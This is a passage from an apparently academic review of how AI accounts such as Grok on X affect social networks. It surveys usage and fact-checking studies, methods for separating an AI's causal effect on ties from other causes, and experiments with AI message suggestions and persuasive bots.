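The finding does not hold everywhere. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* examined Iran's 2021 presidential election and scored accounts from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be automated. The most retweeted 1% of accounts averaged 0.81 in one political community and 0.78 in the other, so the hubs there were probably bots.

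Shuffling labels works well for a large class of accounts but is not very informative for a single account. In the office, the AI has the highest degree of nine accounts, and a randomly placed label would land on that account one time in nine. On a platform with millions of accounts, the same test amounts to reporting the AI's rank.

Older bots mostly addressed people who didn't address them. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that in one set of Twitter data, 19% of interactions went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. With Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, users start the exchange by tagging @grok in a post, and the answer appears publicly underneath. Most other platform assistants, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answer mainly in private, which is one reason Grok is the best-documented case.

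### How many people turn to Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled Grok's replies minute by minute from 7 March 2025, when X integrated the chatbot into its threads, to 28 May. They matched each reply with the post that prompted it, giving 169,137 pairs. In this sample alone, 121,793 different users addressed Grok.

Most of these ties were weak in the sample, where 76.8% of users invoked Grok once and only 1.46% did so five times or more. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because someone who asked Grok five times may appear only once in a sample. The data also come from Grok's first months on the platform, when many people may just have been trying it out.

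Later data show much heavier traffic. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 23,000 posts an hour mentioning @grok between mid-August and mid-November 2025, or nearly four million a week. Mentions reached 7.1 million in the last week of August, but that week the Grok account had posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. Grok answered about 62% of the requests.

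A large share of the requests are for fact-checking. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. A later version of their paper reports 1.56 million. They classed 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots as fact-checking, whereas Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of Grok prompts as verification and Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of Grok interactions as fact-checking. These shares depend on how each team distinguished checking a claim from asking for information, but Grok has a very high in-degree by any of these counts.

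It is less clear how prominent the people asking are, which would affect the account's PageRank. Mei and colleagues found that they had a median of 184 followers, while the median in the spring sample was around 3,000. xAI gave non-paying users wider access in August 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

Grok answers most people who address it, so many of its ties in the reply network are mutual. In the follow network, all its ties point towards it because it can't follow anyone, though it has sometimes promised users that it would follow them back.

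### How many people see the answers

The median Grok reply in the spring sample had 44 impressions (the number of times X displayed it) and no likes, replies or reposts. Mei and colleagues checked each of their sampled replies after 48 hours and found a median of 20 views. Of those replies, 56.9% had no replies and 95.2% had no reposts. The posts that started the same conversations had a median of 39,304 views.

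That contrast overstates how obscure Grok is. Any reply deep in a thread gets less attention than the post at the top, and people called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the conversation began, when most readers had probably stopped reading. It would be fairer to compare Grok's replies with human replies in the same thread.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *@GROKSET*, using 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025 that contain nearly 1.1 million posts. They left out the opening posts and fitted a statistical model that allows for some threads being much busier than others. Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread. (These percentages apply to the number of likes or replies plus one, because the model uses logarithms and many posts have none.) But Grok's posts received more quote posts, which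 share a post with an added comment, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.55 for human posts.

The difference in replies is weaker evidence than it seems because of how Migliarini and colleagues collected the threads. They started with a reply by Grok and worked upwards, fetching the post it answered, then the post that one answered, and so on. Every human post collected this way has at least one reply, while Grok's reply at the bottom may have none. On the model's scale, the step from no replies to one is 0.69, while the estimated gap between Grok and humans is 0.47. The collection method could therefore produce a gap of this size even if readers were equally willing to reply to both. The difference in likes is less affected by this problem, and it is small.

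An account with a low median view count can still receive a lot of attention in total. In the autumn data, Grok's replies averaged 147 views and it posted about 8,500 English replies an hour, which comes to about 30 million views a day. Few individual accounts can match that, although the total includes views by the people who asked. Grok gets this attention from a very large number of replies that each reach a few readers, whereas a celebrity may get the same total from a single post. To calculate a Gini coefficient for X, researchers would need the total views of every account, not just the typical view count of one account's posts.

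### Whether Grok connects people

None of these studies calculates Grok's betweenness, but they show where in a conversation people call on it. In the spring sample, 79.8% of prompts were replies in existing threads. Mei and colleagues classified Grok's role in 41,735 interactions and found that in 42.8% of them it was supporting one side of an argument, opposing the user or ruling on a disputed claim. Grok therefore often enters conversations in which people disagree.

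An AI account may sometimes replace a direct exchange between two users. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections of misinformation, some written by users themselves and others made by calling on Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the human corrections and none of the Grok ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and users chose when to involve Grok. Most of Grok's replies also receive no answer, which may partly explain the absence of attacks. Two people who would have argued directly may now be connected only through the chatbot, or may no longer interact.

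Two strangers who each ask Grok a question are two steps apart in the reply network, but neither is likely to see the other's answer. Information can still pass between users through Grok, because it draws on current posts when it writes. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a conversation about illegal guns in Ontario in which Grok cited what other X users had been discussing. A network of replies and mentions doesn't record that kind of transmission as a tie.

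Political sorting could limit bridging too. People who asked Grok to check facts leaned Republican and people who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic, according to a later version of the paper by Renault and colleagues. If each camp prefers its own bot, even a very central bot may mostly link people who already agree.

The thread-level measures in the GrokSet paper sound as if they should settle the matter, but they describe conversations and not Grok. Migliarini and colleagues treat each thread as a small network in which participants are nodes and replies or mentions are ties. They calculate three measures:

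- Average degree is the average number of other participants that someone interacts with, divided by the number available.
- Reciprocity is the share of connected pairs in which each addresses the other. In the office, if the AI never writes back, this gives 0.6, compared with 0.75 when counting directed ties.
- Transitivity is another name for global clustering.

Transitivity was close to zero in most threads. A minority were tightly knit, with high reciprocity and transitivity, and these usually had fewer than 20 participants. Low transitivity fits a star with Grok at the center, but it also fits a chain in which each person replies to the previous one and Grok is not central. A thread with only one user and Grok can't contain a triangle. The collection method also omits side branches that don't lead to a Grok reply, so it misses any triangles those branches would have completed.

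### Whether anyone would miss it

One way to judge how much people need Grok is to see what else they could have relied on. For doubtful posts, X has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on posts and X displays a note once contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. After dropping deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 questioned posts to compare with the Community Notes records.

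No one had written a note on 84.4% of these posts, and only 3.3% displayed one. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Its median response time was 59 seconds, while displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 5.7% of the displayed notes were there before anyone asked.

So most of these users could not have relied on Community Notes instead of Grok. But a displayed note reaches a wider audience, because it appears under the post for everyone who sees it, while few people open the reply containing Grok's answer. The comparison also doesn't cover other alternatives, since the users might have searched the web or found that another person had already replied with a correction.

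The two systems seem to operate in parallel. After adjusting for features such as topic and engagement, Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more likely to attract requests for a note or to receive a helpful one. The study can't rule out that Grok affects the volunteers, because every post in the analysis had at least one Grok prompt and there were no posts without prompts to compare them with.

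The same limit applies to the other large samples, all of which start from Grok's replies or from requests to it. If a researcher merged the 182,707 GrokSet threads into one network, Grok would have a tie in every thread, its betweenness would be very high, and deleting it would break the network into many pieces. Much the same would happen with any busy account if the researcher had collected only the threads in which it appeared. A researcher also can't tell from such a sample whether people in a thread would have talked to each other more or less if nobody had tagged the chatbot. That requires comparable threads without an AI. The experiments in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) included such threads, and people engaged less with the simulated threads that had AI summaries.

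On the available data, Grok is central in the sense that very many people address it. Its individual answers are not widely seen and rarely spread, even if their combined audience is large. No one has measured whether it bridges groups or whether conversations on X would fragment without it. X may have created a chance to find out. Wack and Warren note that at times of high demand Grok now answers only paying subscribers, which in effect removes the account for everyone else. Researchers could check whether the users it turns away ask other people instead.

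## How can the AI's effect be separated from other causes of change?

Comparing X's paying subscribers with users who are denied access to Grok at busy times would be a risky way to measure Grok's effect on ties. Subscribers probably post more than other users, and busy times probably coincide with events people want to discuss, so subscribers might gain ties even without Grok.

Researchers want to know how a network differs from the one that would have formed over the same period without the AI. They can observe only one of the two, so they need a substitute for the other.

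### What else could explain the change

If employees who use a chatbot lose more ties to colleagues than employees who don't, the chatbot may be the cause. But people who are about to leave the company might let their ties lapse and also take their questions to a chatbot instead of colleagues. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) describes this problem as normal in network data, because the traits that shape people's ties may also shape whether they adopt a treatment and what happens to them afterwards. Its method treats the ties and the treatment as assigned jointly, but it assumes that researchers have observed all such traits.

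That assumption is hard to satisfy, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Ian may have copied Joey, or the two may have become friends because both like thrills. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his taste for thrills and, because friends tend to share this taste, of Ian's too. Ian's taste affects what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. The same would be true if Ian and Joey had both stopped asking colleagues for help and started asking a chatbot.

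Collecting more characteristics helps only if they include the right ones. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among instant-messaging users. The study matched users on 46 characteristics, but a trait that nobody recorded could still account for some of the apparent influence. To rule this out, researchers must measure either the hidden traits that affect ties or the ones that affect behaviour.

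People with ties to each other tend to share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. If a department starts working from home in the same month it gets an AI assistant, its members may talk less for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

An ordinary A/B test controls for hidden traits by giving a feature to a random half of the users and comparing the two halves. But it assumes that one person's treatment doesn't change another person's outcome. Violations of this assumption, called interference, are hard to avoid when the outcome is a tie, because every tie involves two people.

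Suppose a company gives an assistant to 50 of its 100 employees, and ten of them each stop talking to a different colleague who doesn't have it. The company has lost ten ties, but a comparison of the two halves shows no difference because each half has lost ten contacts. If those ten assistant users then pair up and form five new ties among themselves, their half regains its ten contacts while the other half is still down by ten. The assistant now appears to increase people's ties, although the company has five fewer than before.

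Networks also change after a burst of attention, whether or not an AI is present. For example, the members of a forum might each talk to 10 others in a normal month, 30 in the month of an election, and 15 in the month after. If the forum introduced an AI account at the peak, a simple before-and-after comparison would show that half the ties disappeared after it arrived.

A platform's launch can itself cause a burst of activity. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the first twelve days of Moltbook, a network for AI agents. Accounts that arrived early had collected many more upvotes than later ones, before any correction for their extra time on the platform. An AI account present since a platform's first day could therefore look central partly because of its head start.

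Errors in identifying bots can also look like changes in the network. On a platform with 900 people and 100 bots, a classifier that catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 135 accounts, a third of which belong to people. Removing these accounts leaves a supposedly human-only network that is missing 45 people and still includes 10 bots. If the bots later become more convincing and the classifier catches only half of them, this network will include 50 bots, and the ties of the additional 40 will look like new ties between humans. If the classifier tends to flag very active people, removing them will make the human network look more fragmented than it is.

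Researchers don't need a classifier to identify an official AI account such as Grok's, but their data may still be incomplete. Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so Price and colleagues were missing an unknown number of ties, mostly to the accounts with the most popular posts. A similar limit would understate the centrality of a busy AI account.

Finally, a predictor and an outcome may be calculated from the same ties. Suppose a researcher asks whether people who direct a larger share of their ties to an AI have fewer human contacts. Carla has ties to three colleagues and the AI, so the AI's share is 25%. If one colleague retires, the AI's share rises to 33% and her human contacts fall to two. Across many people, this produces a strong correlation even if the AI affects nobody. Using the number of messages sent to the AI as the predictor, instead of its share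 of ties, removes this particular link.

### Randomising whole groups

Interference matters less when people who might affect one another all get the same treatment. Huq and colleagues randomised whole chat sessions, so everyone a participant could meet had the same kind of AI assistance, or none. This design can show that an assistant changed who ended up grouped with whom. But the steps in between weren't randomised, so the link between friendlier messages and people staying in mixed groups is still a correlation, as the team acknowledges.

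A platform can't easily be divided into sessions, because nearly everyone is connected. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, describe an A/B test as an attempt to sample two parallel universes, one in which everyone has the feature and one in which nobody does. The quantity of interest is the average difference between them:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[Y_i(\text{all treated}) - Y_i(\text{none treated})\right]$$

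where $Y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$, such as the number of people she talks to. If Anna has the feature and her friend Ben doesn't, neither of them is fully in either universe.

Researchers therefore have to decide when a person's situation is close enough to one in which everyone has the AI, or one in which no one does. The strictest rule based only on direct contacts requires the person and all her contacts to have the same treatment. If a coin toss decides whether each user gets the AI, someone with ten contacts has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting it along with all of them. Among 100,000 such users, only about 49 would qualify as treated under this rule.

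Graph cluster randomisation makes this much more likely. An algorithm divides the network into clusters with few ties between them, and the coin toss decides for a whole cluster. If a user and her ten contacts all belong to one cluster, her chance rises to one in two. If they are spread over three clusters, it is one in eight. The analysis then gives each qualifying person a weight equal to one divided by her chance of qualifying:

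$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\frac{E_i^1 Y_i}{\pi_i^1} - \frac{E_i^0 Y_i}{\pi_i^0}\right]$$

Here $E_i^1$ is 1 if person $i$ and all her contacts are treated and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i^1$ is the probability that $E_i^1 = 1$. $E_i^0$ and $\pi_i^0$ are defined the same way for the case where none of them are treated. Without the weights, the result would mostly describe people whose contacts all know each other and would underrepresent people who connect different groups.

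Ugander and colleagues prove that when researchers randomise individuals, the variance of this estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of contacts people have. When researchers randomise suitable clusters instead, the variance grows only linearly, provided that the number of people within reach doesn't increase too quickly with each additional step through the network. Researchers can also require only some of a person's contacts, for example 80%, to share her treatment. More people then qualify, but the estimate is biased if the remaining contacts affect her outcome.

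Randomizing by cluster raises two problems specific to AI agents and network structure. The AI may carry information between clusters, as Grok can by drawing on current posts. And if the outcome is fragmentation, researchers most want to study the ties between clusters, but the design works best when there are few of them. If half the clusters are treated, both clusters are treated in about a quarter of pairs and neither is treated in another quarter, so researchers can compare the ties within these two groups of pairs. They should define the clusters from ties recorded before the AI arrived, since later ties are part of the outcome.

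A company that plans to give every community the AI eventually can randomise the order in which they get it. Suppose one community gets it in March and a similar one in June. By June, ties between political camps have fallen from 100 to 70 in the first community and from 100 to 80 in the second. The second community's decline shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the AI is a loss of 10 ties, not 30. This comparison accounts for a burst of attention if it affects both communities equally. It doesn't work if communities chose when to start, because the keenest might already have been changing.

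Staged release can also help when nobody has a map of the network. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) refers to an estimator by Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu that uses a staggered rollout. The estimator tracks how the average outcome changes as the share of people with access grows, then extrapolates to everyone having access.

### Measuring exposure through contacts

When researchers can only randomise individuals, they can look at how many of a person's contacts received the AI, as well as whether the person did. For example, if Ben has no assistant but four of his five contacts do, he may get fewer questions from them. Researchers can estimate this spillover by comparing him with someone who also has five contacts, only one of whom has the assistant. The two people need the same number of contacts because people with many contacts rarely have a very high or very low share of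 them assigned the AI.

This comparison requires a fairly complete record of ties. *Design-Based and Network Sampling-Based Uncertainties in Network Experiments* (Sakamoto and Shimizu, 2025) surveys 29 economics papers on network experiments, all of which reported ordinary regressions. Many such regressions include several measures of exposure, such as the share of someone's friends who are treated and the share of their friends' friends who are. If these measures are correlated and people respond differently to exposure, the estimate for one measure can absorb part of the effect of the other. Missing ties can cause the same problem. The paper shows that the estimated spillover can even have the wrong sign.

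An AI mediator may apply to a conversation rather than a person, so researchers must also decide whether Anna and Ben's chat should have message suggestions when only Anna is assigned them. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (Kuriksha and Hung, 2026) proposes tossing a coin for each such pair. If half the users are assigned suggestions, they have them in about 75% of their conversations, and the other users have them in about 25%. Because this difference in exposure is 50 percentage points, researchers double the difference in outcomes between the two groups to estimate the effect of changing every conversation from having no suggestions to having them.

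Kuriksha and Hung use each person's random assignment rather than her actual exposure, which also depends on whom she talks to. Their estimate remains valid even if researchers misjudge how much each tie matters, but it assumes that outcomes change in proportion to the share of treated ties and that the network is sparse.

### Why sixty sessions count for more than 557 people

The main experiment by Huq and colleagues had 557 participants in 60 sessions, 20 for each of three conditions. Assortativity describes a whole session, so at any point there are 60 values to compare, not 557. The team measured it five times per session, which gives 300 values, but values from the same session are related. Participants who have sorted themselves by opinion in round three will probably still be sorted in round four, so the uncertainty has to be calculated across sessions.

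More people per session make each value more precise, but they don't remove the differences between sessions. One session may have an unusually angry participant or a topic that divides people sharply. If $m$ is the number of sessions per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\right)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ measures how much sessions really differ from each other and $\sigma_w$ is the random error that comes from having few people and ties in each.

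Suppose both are 0.2, about the error calculated earlier for the office of eight. With 20 sessions per condition, the standard error is 0.089, and the experiment would have a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.25 or more. Doubling the number of people in each session lowers the standard error to 0.077, assuming this halves $\sigma_w^2$. Doubling the number of sessions instead lowers it to 0.063, the lowest it could reach with 20 sessions per condition, however many people were in each. Adjusting for each session's starting value, as Huq and her coauthors did, can also reduce the unexplained differences between sessions.

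Testing several versions of a treatment quickly increases the number of networks needed. *Experimenting with Networks* (Chandrasekhar and Jackson, 2025) describes a hypothetical programme with three features, each at a low, medium or high level, which makes 27 combinations plus a control condition. At 30 independent networks for each, the experiment needs 840. The paper suggests testing many combinations anyway and using statistical methods to merge those with similar effects, because researchers learn nothing about combinations they drop in advance.

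Chandrasekhar and Jackson generally prefer many independent networks to one large one. A social media platform is usually a single network, but it may contain communities isolated enough to count as separate networks. If information given to a few people reaches everyone, then everyone is effectively treated, and even a platform with millions of users has no comparison group.

### Trials in which the network is the outcome

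Most network experiments study how something spreads along existing ties, and fewer examine whether a treatment changes the ties themselves. Chandrasekhar and Jackson describe research by Banerjee and colleagues on microfinance in India. The researchers mapped networks in 75 Karnataka villages before and after lenders entered some of the villages. In Hyderabad, they randomised access to microfinance across 102 neighbourhoods and mapped the networks only once, afterwards. Random assignment made the neighbourhoods comparable, so those without microfinance could serve as the baseline in place of an earlier map.

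A trial in Honduras is closer to the case of a private AI assistant, because it gave some people a new source of information that their neighbours didn't have. In *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) followed 8,331 people in 110 villages, where health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months. The researchers randomised the share of households visited in each village, from none to all, and which ones were visited. Before and after the programme, they asked participants whom they would go to for health advice and who came to them for it.

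Compared with people in villages without the programme, participants' advice ties fell by 12.9% in villages where at most 30% of households took part and rose by 8.0% where at least half did. The average change across everyone in the programme villages, including people who didn't take part, was only 0.06%. A pilot that gives an AI assistant to a tenth of a company's staff could therefore have the opposite effect to a company-wide release. Such a reversal would also violate the assumption of proportional effects behind Kuriksha and Hung's method, and make it risky to extrapolate from the early stages of a rollout.

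Ties were lost mainly between people who had received the programme and people who hadn't. In villages without the programme, 64.4% of advice ties lasted until the second survey. In villages where few households took part, the reported odds imply that about 57% of ties from participants to non-participants lasted, as did 53% of ties from non-participants to participants. Among participants, about 72% lasted. The overall shape of the village networks barely changed, so a study that measured only village-wide structure could have missed which ties were lost.

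One of the most striking results may partly reflect how the groups were defined. Papamichalis and colleagues report that, in villages with few participants, non-participants who had a tie to a participant at the start lost 54% of their advice ties, while other non-participants gained 9%. But everyone in the first group had at least one tie to lose, whereas the comparison group in villages without the programme included people who had none. Some of these starting ties would have lapsed anyway. Together, the two groups of non-participants in these villages lost 5.1%, which was not statistically significant. In villages with many participants, the first group lost 19%, the second gained 31%, and the average change was 3.8%. A fairer comparison would use people in villages without the programme who had similar ties at the start.

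Researchers studying an AI assistant could make the same mistake by following the colleagues its users used to ask for help. These colleagues were probably already unusually popular sources of advice, so requests to them would likely have fallen somewhat even without the assistant.

### Modelling change without randomisation

Often nobody randomised anything, and researchers have only a series of network maps. Stochastic actor-oriented models are a common way to analyse them. Snijders, van de Bunt and Steglich, in *Introduction to Stochastic Actor-Based Models for Network Dynamics*, explain how these models break the change between two maps into many small steps. At each step, one person gets the chance to add a tie, drop a tie or do nothing. The model gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of features, or effects, of the network that would result:

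$$f_i(\beta, x) = \sum_k \beta_k s_{ki}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the possible network, $s_{ki}$ is the amount of effect $k$ around person $i$, and $\beta_k$ is the effect's weight. Typical effects are the number of ties a person has, how many of them are returned, and how many go to similar people. The probability of an option is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores.

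Suppose Ines joins the office of eight and supports the move to another city. She hasn't asked anyone for advice yet. Emil, who opposes the move, has asked her for advice, while Alice, who supports it, hasn't. The weights are −2 for each tie, 1.5 for a returned tie and 0.5 for a tie to someone who shares her view. Doing nothing scores 0, asking Emil scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and asking Alice scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. If these are her only options, the probabilities are 55% for doing nothing, 33% for asking Emil and 12% for asking Alice.

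If Emil agreed with her about the move, his score would rise to 0, and the odds of asking him rather than doing nothing would rise from 0.61 to 1. A coefficient of 0.5 on similarity thus multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. This applies to a single choice between options that are otherwise alike, and doesn't mean that the final network will have 65% more ties between similar people.

To estimate the weights, the software starts from the first observed network and simulates many sequences of small steps. It adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the next observed one, for example in the number of returned ties. An extended version models ties and opinions together to estimate both selection and influence. Researchers are still actively developing the method. The *Manual for RSiena* by Ripley, Snijders and colleagues (2026), which documents the main software package,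 covers networks whose members join and leave, weights that change over time and several networks that develop together.

Exponential random graph models use similar effects but usually describe a single map. They estimate whether patterns such as triangles or ties between similar people are more common than expected, given the rest of the network. To study an AI's effect, researchers would have to compare maps from different times or places.

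Relational event models use the timestamps of individual messages to estimate how past messages affect the rate at which one person writes to another. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a one-unit increase in some measure of past messages multiplies that rate by about 1.65. These models suit public threads better than actor-oriented models, which assume that ties last, as friendships do, while a reply happens at one moment. Researchers can add up messages over a month and treat the total as a tie, but they then lose the order of the replies.

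An AI account that replies to thousands of people strains several other assumptions of actor-oriented models:

- The models assume that people control their outgoing ties. Grok usually replies because a user has tagged it, so the user largely decides whether the tie exists.
- Only one tie changes at a time, without coordination. When a company updates the model behind an AI account, the account's behaviour towards thousands of users can change at once.
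- Formally, every actor knows the whole network, although in practice the effects mostly concern a person's own contacts and their contacts. This is plausible in a school class but not on a platform with millions of users.
- The current network is supposed to contain everything relevant to the next change. An AI that stores past conversations could respond to ties that no longer appear on the map.

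The models can let some actors change ties more often than others, but a single set of weights is unlikely to describe both Grok and the people who tag it. It may be better to model only the ties between people and include each person's use of the AI as a characteristic. Researchers could also record who uses which AI as a second network that develops alongside the first.

Neither solution removes the problem of hidden traits. Shalizi and Thomas note that models of this kind separate selection from influence only by making strong assumptions about their mathematical form and by assuming that the measured characteristics capture everything relevant. The weight on AI use could therefore still reflect the traits of the people who use it. If groups were assigned the AI at random, hidden traits would be a much less likely explanation for a difference between those with the AI and those without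 it. The model could then help show whether the AI ended existing ties or made new ones less likely to form.

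## What have experiments with people found?

In four experiments, an AI system acted on a group of people who could then choose their own ties. The AI was a mediator that suggested messages in the first experiment, an account people could follow in the second, a set of simple bots in the third, and a recommender of people to follow in the fourth.

### Message suggestions and the choice of group

Huq and colleagues recruited 711 people in the United States for 80 online sessions, each with 6 to 15 participants. Everyone first rated seven political statements, on subjects such as immigration and gun control, on a seven-point scale. The team then divided each session into chat groups of three or four people to discuss one of these subjects in four three-minute rounds. After every round, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

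Twenty sessions had no AI. In another 40, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a new suggestion whenever someone in the group posted a message, and participants could send it, edit it or ignore it. Half of these sessions had "individual" assistance, for which the model received only the user's opinion and an instruction to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". The other half had "relational" assistance, for which the model also received the other members' opinions and instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. For a user who opposed stricter immigration rules, the individual version proposed a line dismissing "fear-driven narratives". The relational version proposed a message that acknowledged that children's safety mattered, then argued that migrants could enrich the community.

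Under relational assistance, assortativity by opinion fell by an average of 0.135 over the session. Its trend was 0.056 per round lower than in the sessions without AI (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.095, p = .004). Under individual assistance, the trend differed from the sessions without AI by only 0.010 per round, which could easily be chance. The two kinds of assistance differed by 0.046 per round. The margin of error for that difference should be about 0.039, as in the other comparisons, because each condition had 20 sessions. So the content of the suggestions probably mattered, not just the presence of an AI.

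The p-value may be somewhat too favourable, because the description of the regression mentions no adjustment for repeated measurements of the same session.

Individual assistance made the opinions of different groups move apart faster. The distance between them grew by 0.108 per round without AI, and by a further 0.184 with individual assistance (p = .004). Participants in these sessions also gained conversation partners faster, although the number of groups did not detectably change. More partners in the same number of groups means that group sizes became more uneven. For example, nine people in three groups of three have two partners each, but in groups of six, two and one they average 3.6.

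This may explain why the groups moved apart while assortativity stayed about the same. Most ties in an uneven session belong to the largest group. If that group stays mixed while people with stronger views move into small groups, the average distance between groups will grow but the correlation across ties will hardly change. The published averages aren't enough to confirm that this happened. Still, researchers who measured only assortativity would have concluded that individual assistance had no structural effect.

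These changes came mostly from people moving between groups, since only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance.

### Does a friendlier tone explain the mixing?

Huq and her coauthors propose that relational suggestions make messages more positive, that positive conversations keep people with different opinions in the same group, and that the model then adapts its next suggestions to the more mixed group.

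The evidence for the first step is strong. Under relational assistance, 37.0% of messages came from the AI. Across both versions, when participants adopted a suggestion, they sent it unedited 96.3% of the time. Software that scores the tone of text from −1 to 1 rated messages 0.136 higher under relational assistance than without AI, and 0.048 higher under individual assistance. Even the messages participants wrote themselves were 0.047 more positive under relational assistance.

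A quarter of the participants with relational assistance never used a suggestion. But those who relied on the AI more also sent more messages, so its style could dominate a conversation even if several people in it ignored the suggestions. Heavy users did not end up in more mixed groups than light users. An ordinary A/B test comparing heavy and light users could have found no effect, because the suggestions affected everyone in the group.

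The second step is less certain. People with AI assistance switched groups about as often as people without it, so any effect had to come from who moved and where they went. Huq and colleagues modelled how the spread of opinions in a group depended on the previous round's conversation. They report that many positive messages predicted a wider spread in the next round. In their model, the effect of a one-point rise in tone depends on $m$, the number of messages in the group that round:

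$$\text{effect of tone} = -1.267 + 0.042m$$

A friendlier tone predicted a wider spread of opinions in the next round only when a group exchanged more than about 30 messages in three minutes. The study's estimated averages range from about 12 to 21 messages, so in a typical group a friendlier tone predicted a narrower spread, and the proposed mechanism would apply only to the busiest groups. The turning point is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the 0.042 estimate runs from 0.001 to 0.082.

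A separate analysis of whole sessions fits better with the proposal that assistance affects later assortativity through tone. After accounting for message volume and tone, it detected no direct link between either kind of assistance and later assortativity. However, with 60 sessions, it could have missed a direct effect.

For the third step, the team examined how people wrote to those who disagreed with them. Without AI, tone dropped by 0.028 for each extra point of disagreement with the rest of the group. Relational assistance offset 0.026 of this drop and individual assistance offset 0.021. Only the relational effect was statistically significant, but the two effects are so close that they give little evidence of a difference between the versions.

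The team also tested whether people could adopt the relational style without an AI writing for them. In 20 more sessions, 154 people saw a permanent on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Messages became slightly more positive (by 0.036), but assortativity stayed flat. Its trend was 0.041 per round lower under relational AI assistance than with the reminder (p = .002).

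This comparison is weaker than the others because people weren't randomly assigned to the reminder or the AI. The team ran the main experiment in July and August 2025 and the reminder sessions in May 2026, so differences in the political news or in the people who signed up could have contributed to the result. Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show which part of the AI's help mattered, because the AI's suggestions did several things a reminder doesn't. They saved effort, turned general advice into specific sentences, and adapted to the people present.

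The individual version was instructed to be firm and avoid compromise, which also sets it apart from the writing assistance most people use. A phone's suggested replies, for example, don't usually follow such instructions. The team nevertheless regards this version as similar to common forms of personalisation. The relational version relied on a survey of every group member's opinion. An assistant in an ordinary group chat would have to infer those opinions from what people write, and might get them wrong.

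### A personal bot with the correct answer

In a preregistered experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election, the AI was a participant that people could follow. In each of three rounds, participants rated the truth of a factual statement about a topic such as inflation or immigration on a five-point scale and explained their rating. They then saw three other answers and could revise their own. Finally, they saw six answers and chose three of the respondents to follow. Answers from those three were then more likely to appear in later rounds.

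In the control condition, all of these answers came from people. In the treatment condition, one answer always came from a bot that the researchers had given the correct verdict. The bot, built on ChatGPT, wrote a short argument for each participant, using the news sources and style of persuasion that a model predicted the participant would prefer. Participants knew only that the study might include bots.

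Beliefs moved towards the truth by about 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. On network structure, the researchers reported that 70.2% of the treated participants followed the bot at least once, and that the people they followed were more accurate than those followed in the control condition.

Chance could produce the figure of 70.2%, so it does not establish that participants preferred the bot. The bot was always among the six accounts on display, so anyone choosing three at random would follow it half the time. If people made a new random choice in each of the three rounds, 87.5% would follow it at least once, since $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. However, participants kept following an account unless they removed it. If everyone chose at random in the first round and never changed their selection, the figure would be 50%. The observed share lies between these two baselines.

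The share of rounds in which people followed the bot is more informative, and it must have been roughly 55%, only slightly more than random choice would produce. This estimate comes from how far beliefs moved, which was an average of 0.473 points in rounds where participants followed the bot, 0.210 in the others, and about 0.35 overall. The researchers compared how often participants followed the bot with how often control participants followed the most accurate person on display, and found no significant difference (p = 0.118). People may therefore have been drawn to accurate answers, whether or not a bot wrote them.

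The second result is that the followed people's answers were closer to the truth in the treatment condition. Their average error was 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control condition, on a scale from 0 (fully correct) to 4 (fully wrong). One table in the preprint appears to swap the labels of the two conditions, but the supplement also reports lower error in the treatment condition, both before and after the election.

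The researchers' method of calculating this score favours the treatment condition. Whenever someone followed three accounts, the researchers dropped the most accurate one and averaged the other two. In the treatment condition, this removes the bot if the participant followed it, but in the control condition it removes the most accurate human. Suppose the available people score 1, 2 and 3, where lower is more accurate. A control participant who follows all three loses the 1, so the average is 2.5. A treated participant who follows the bot and two of these people loses the bot, so the average is 1.5, 2 or 2.5 depending on the pair, with a mean of 2. The treated participant seems to have found more accurate people, although both chose from the same three.

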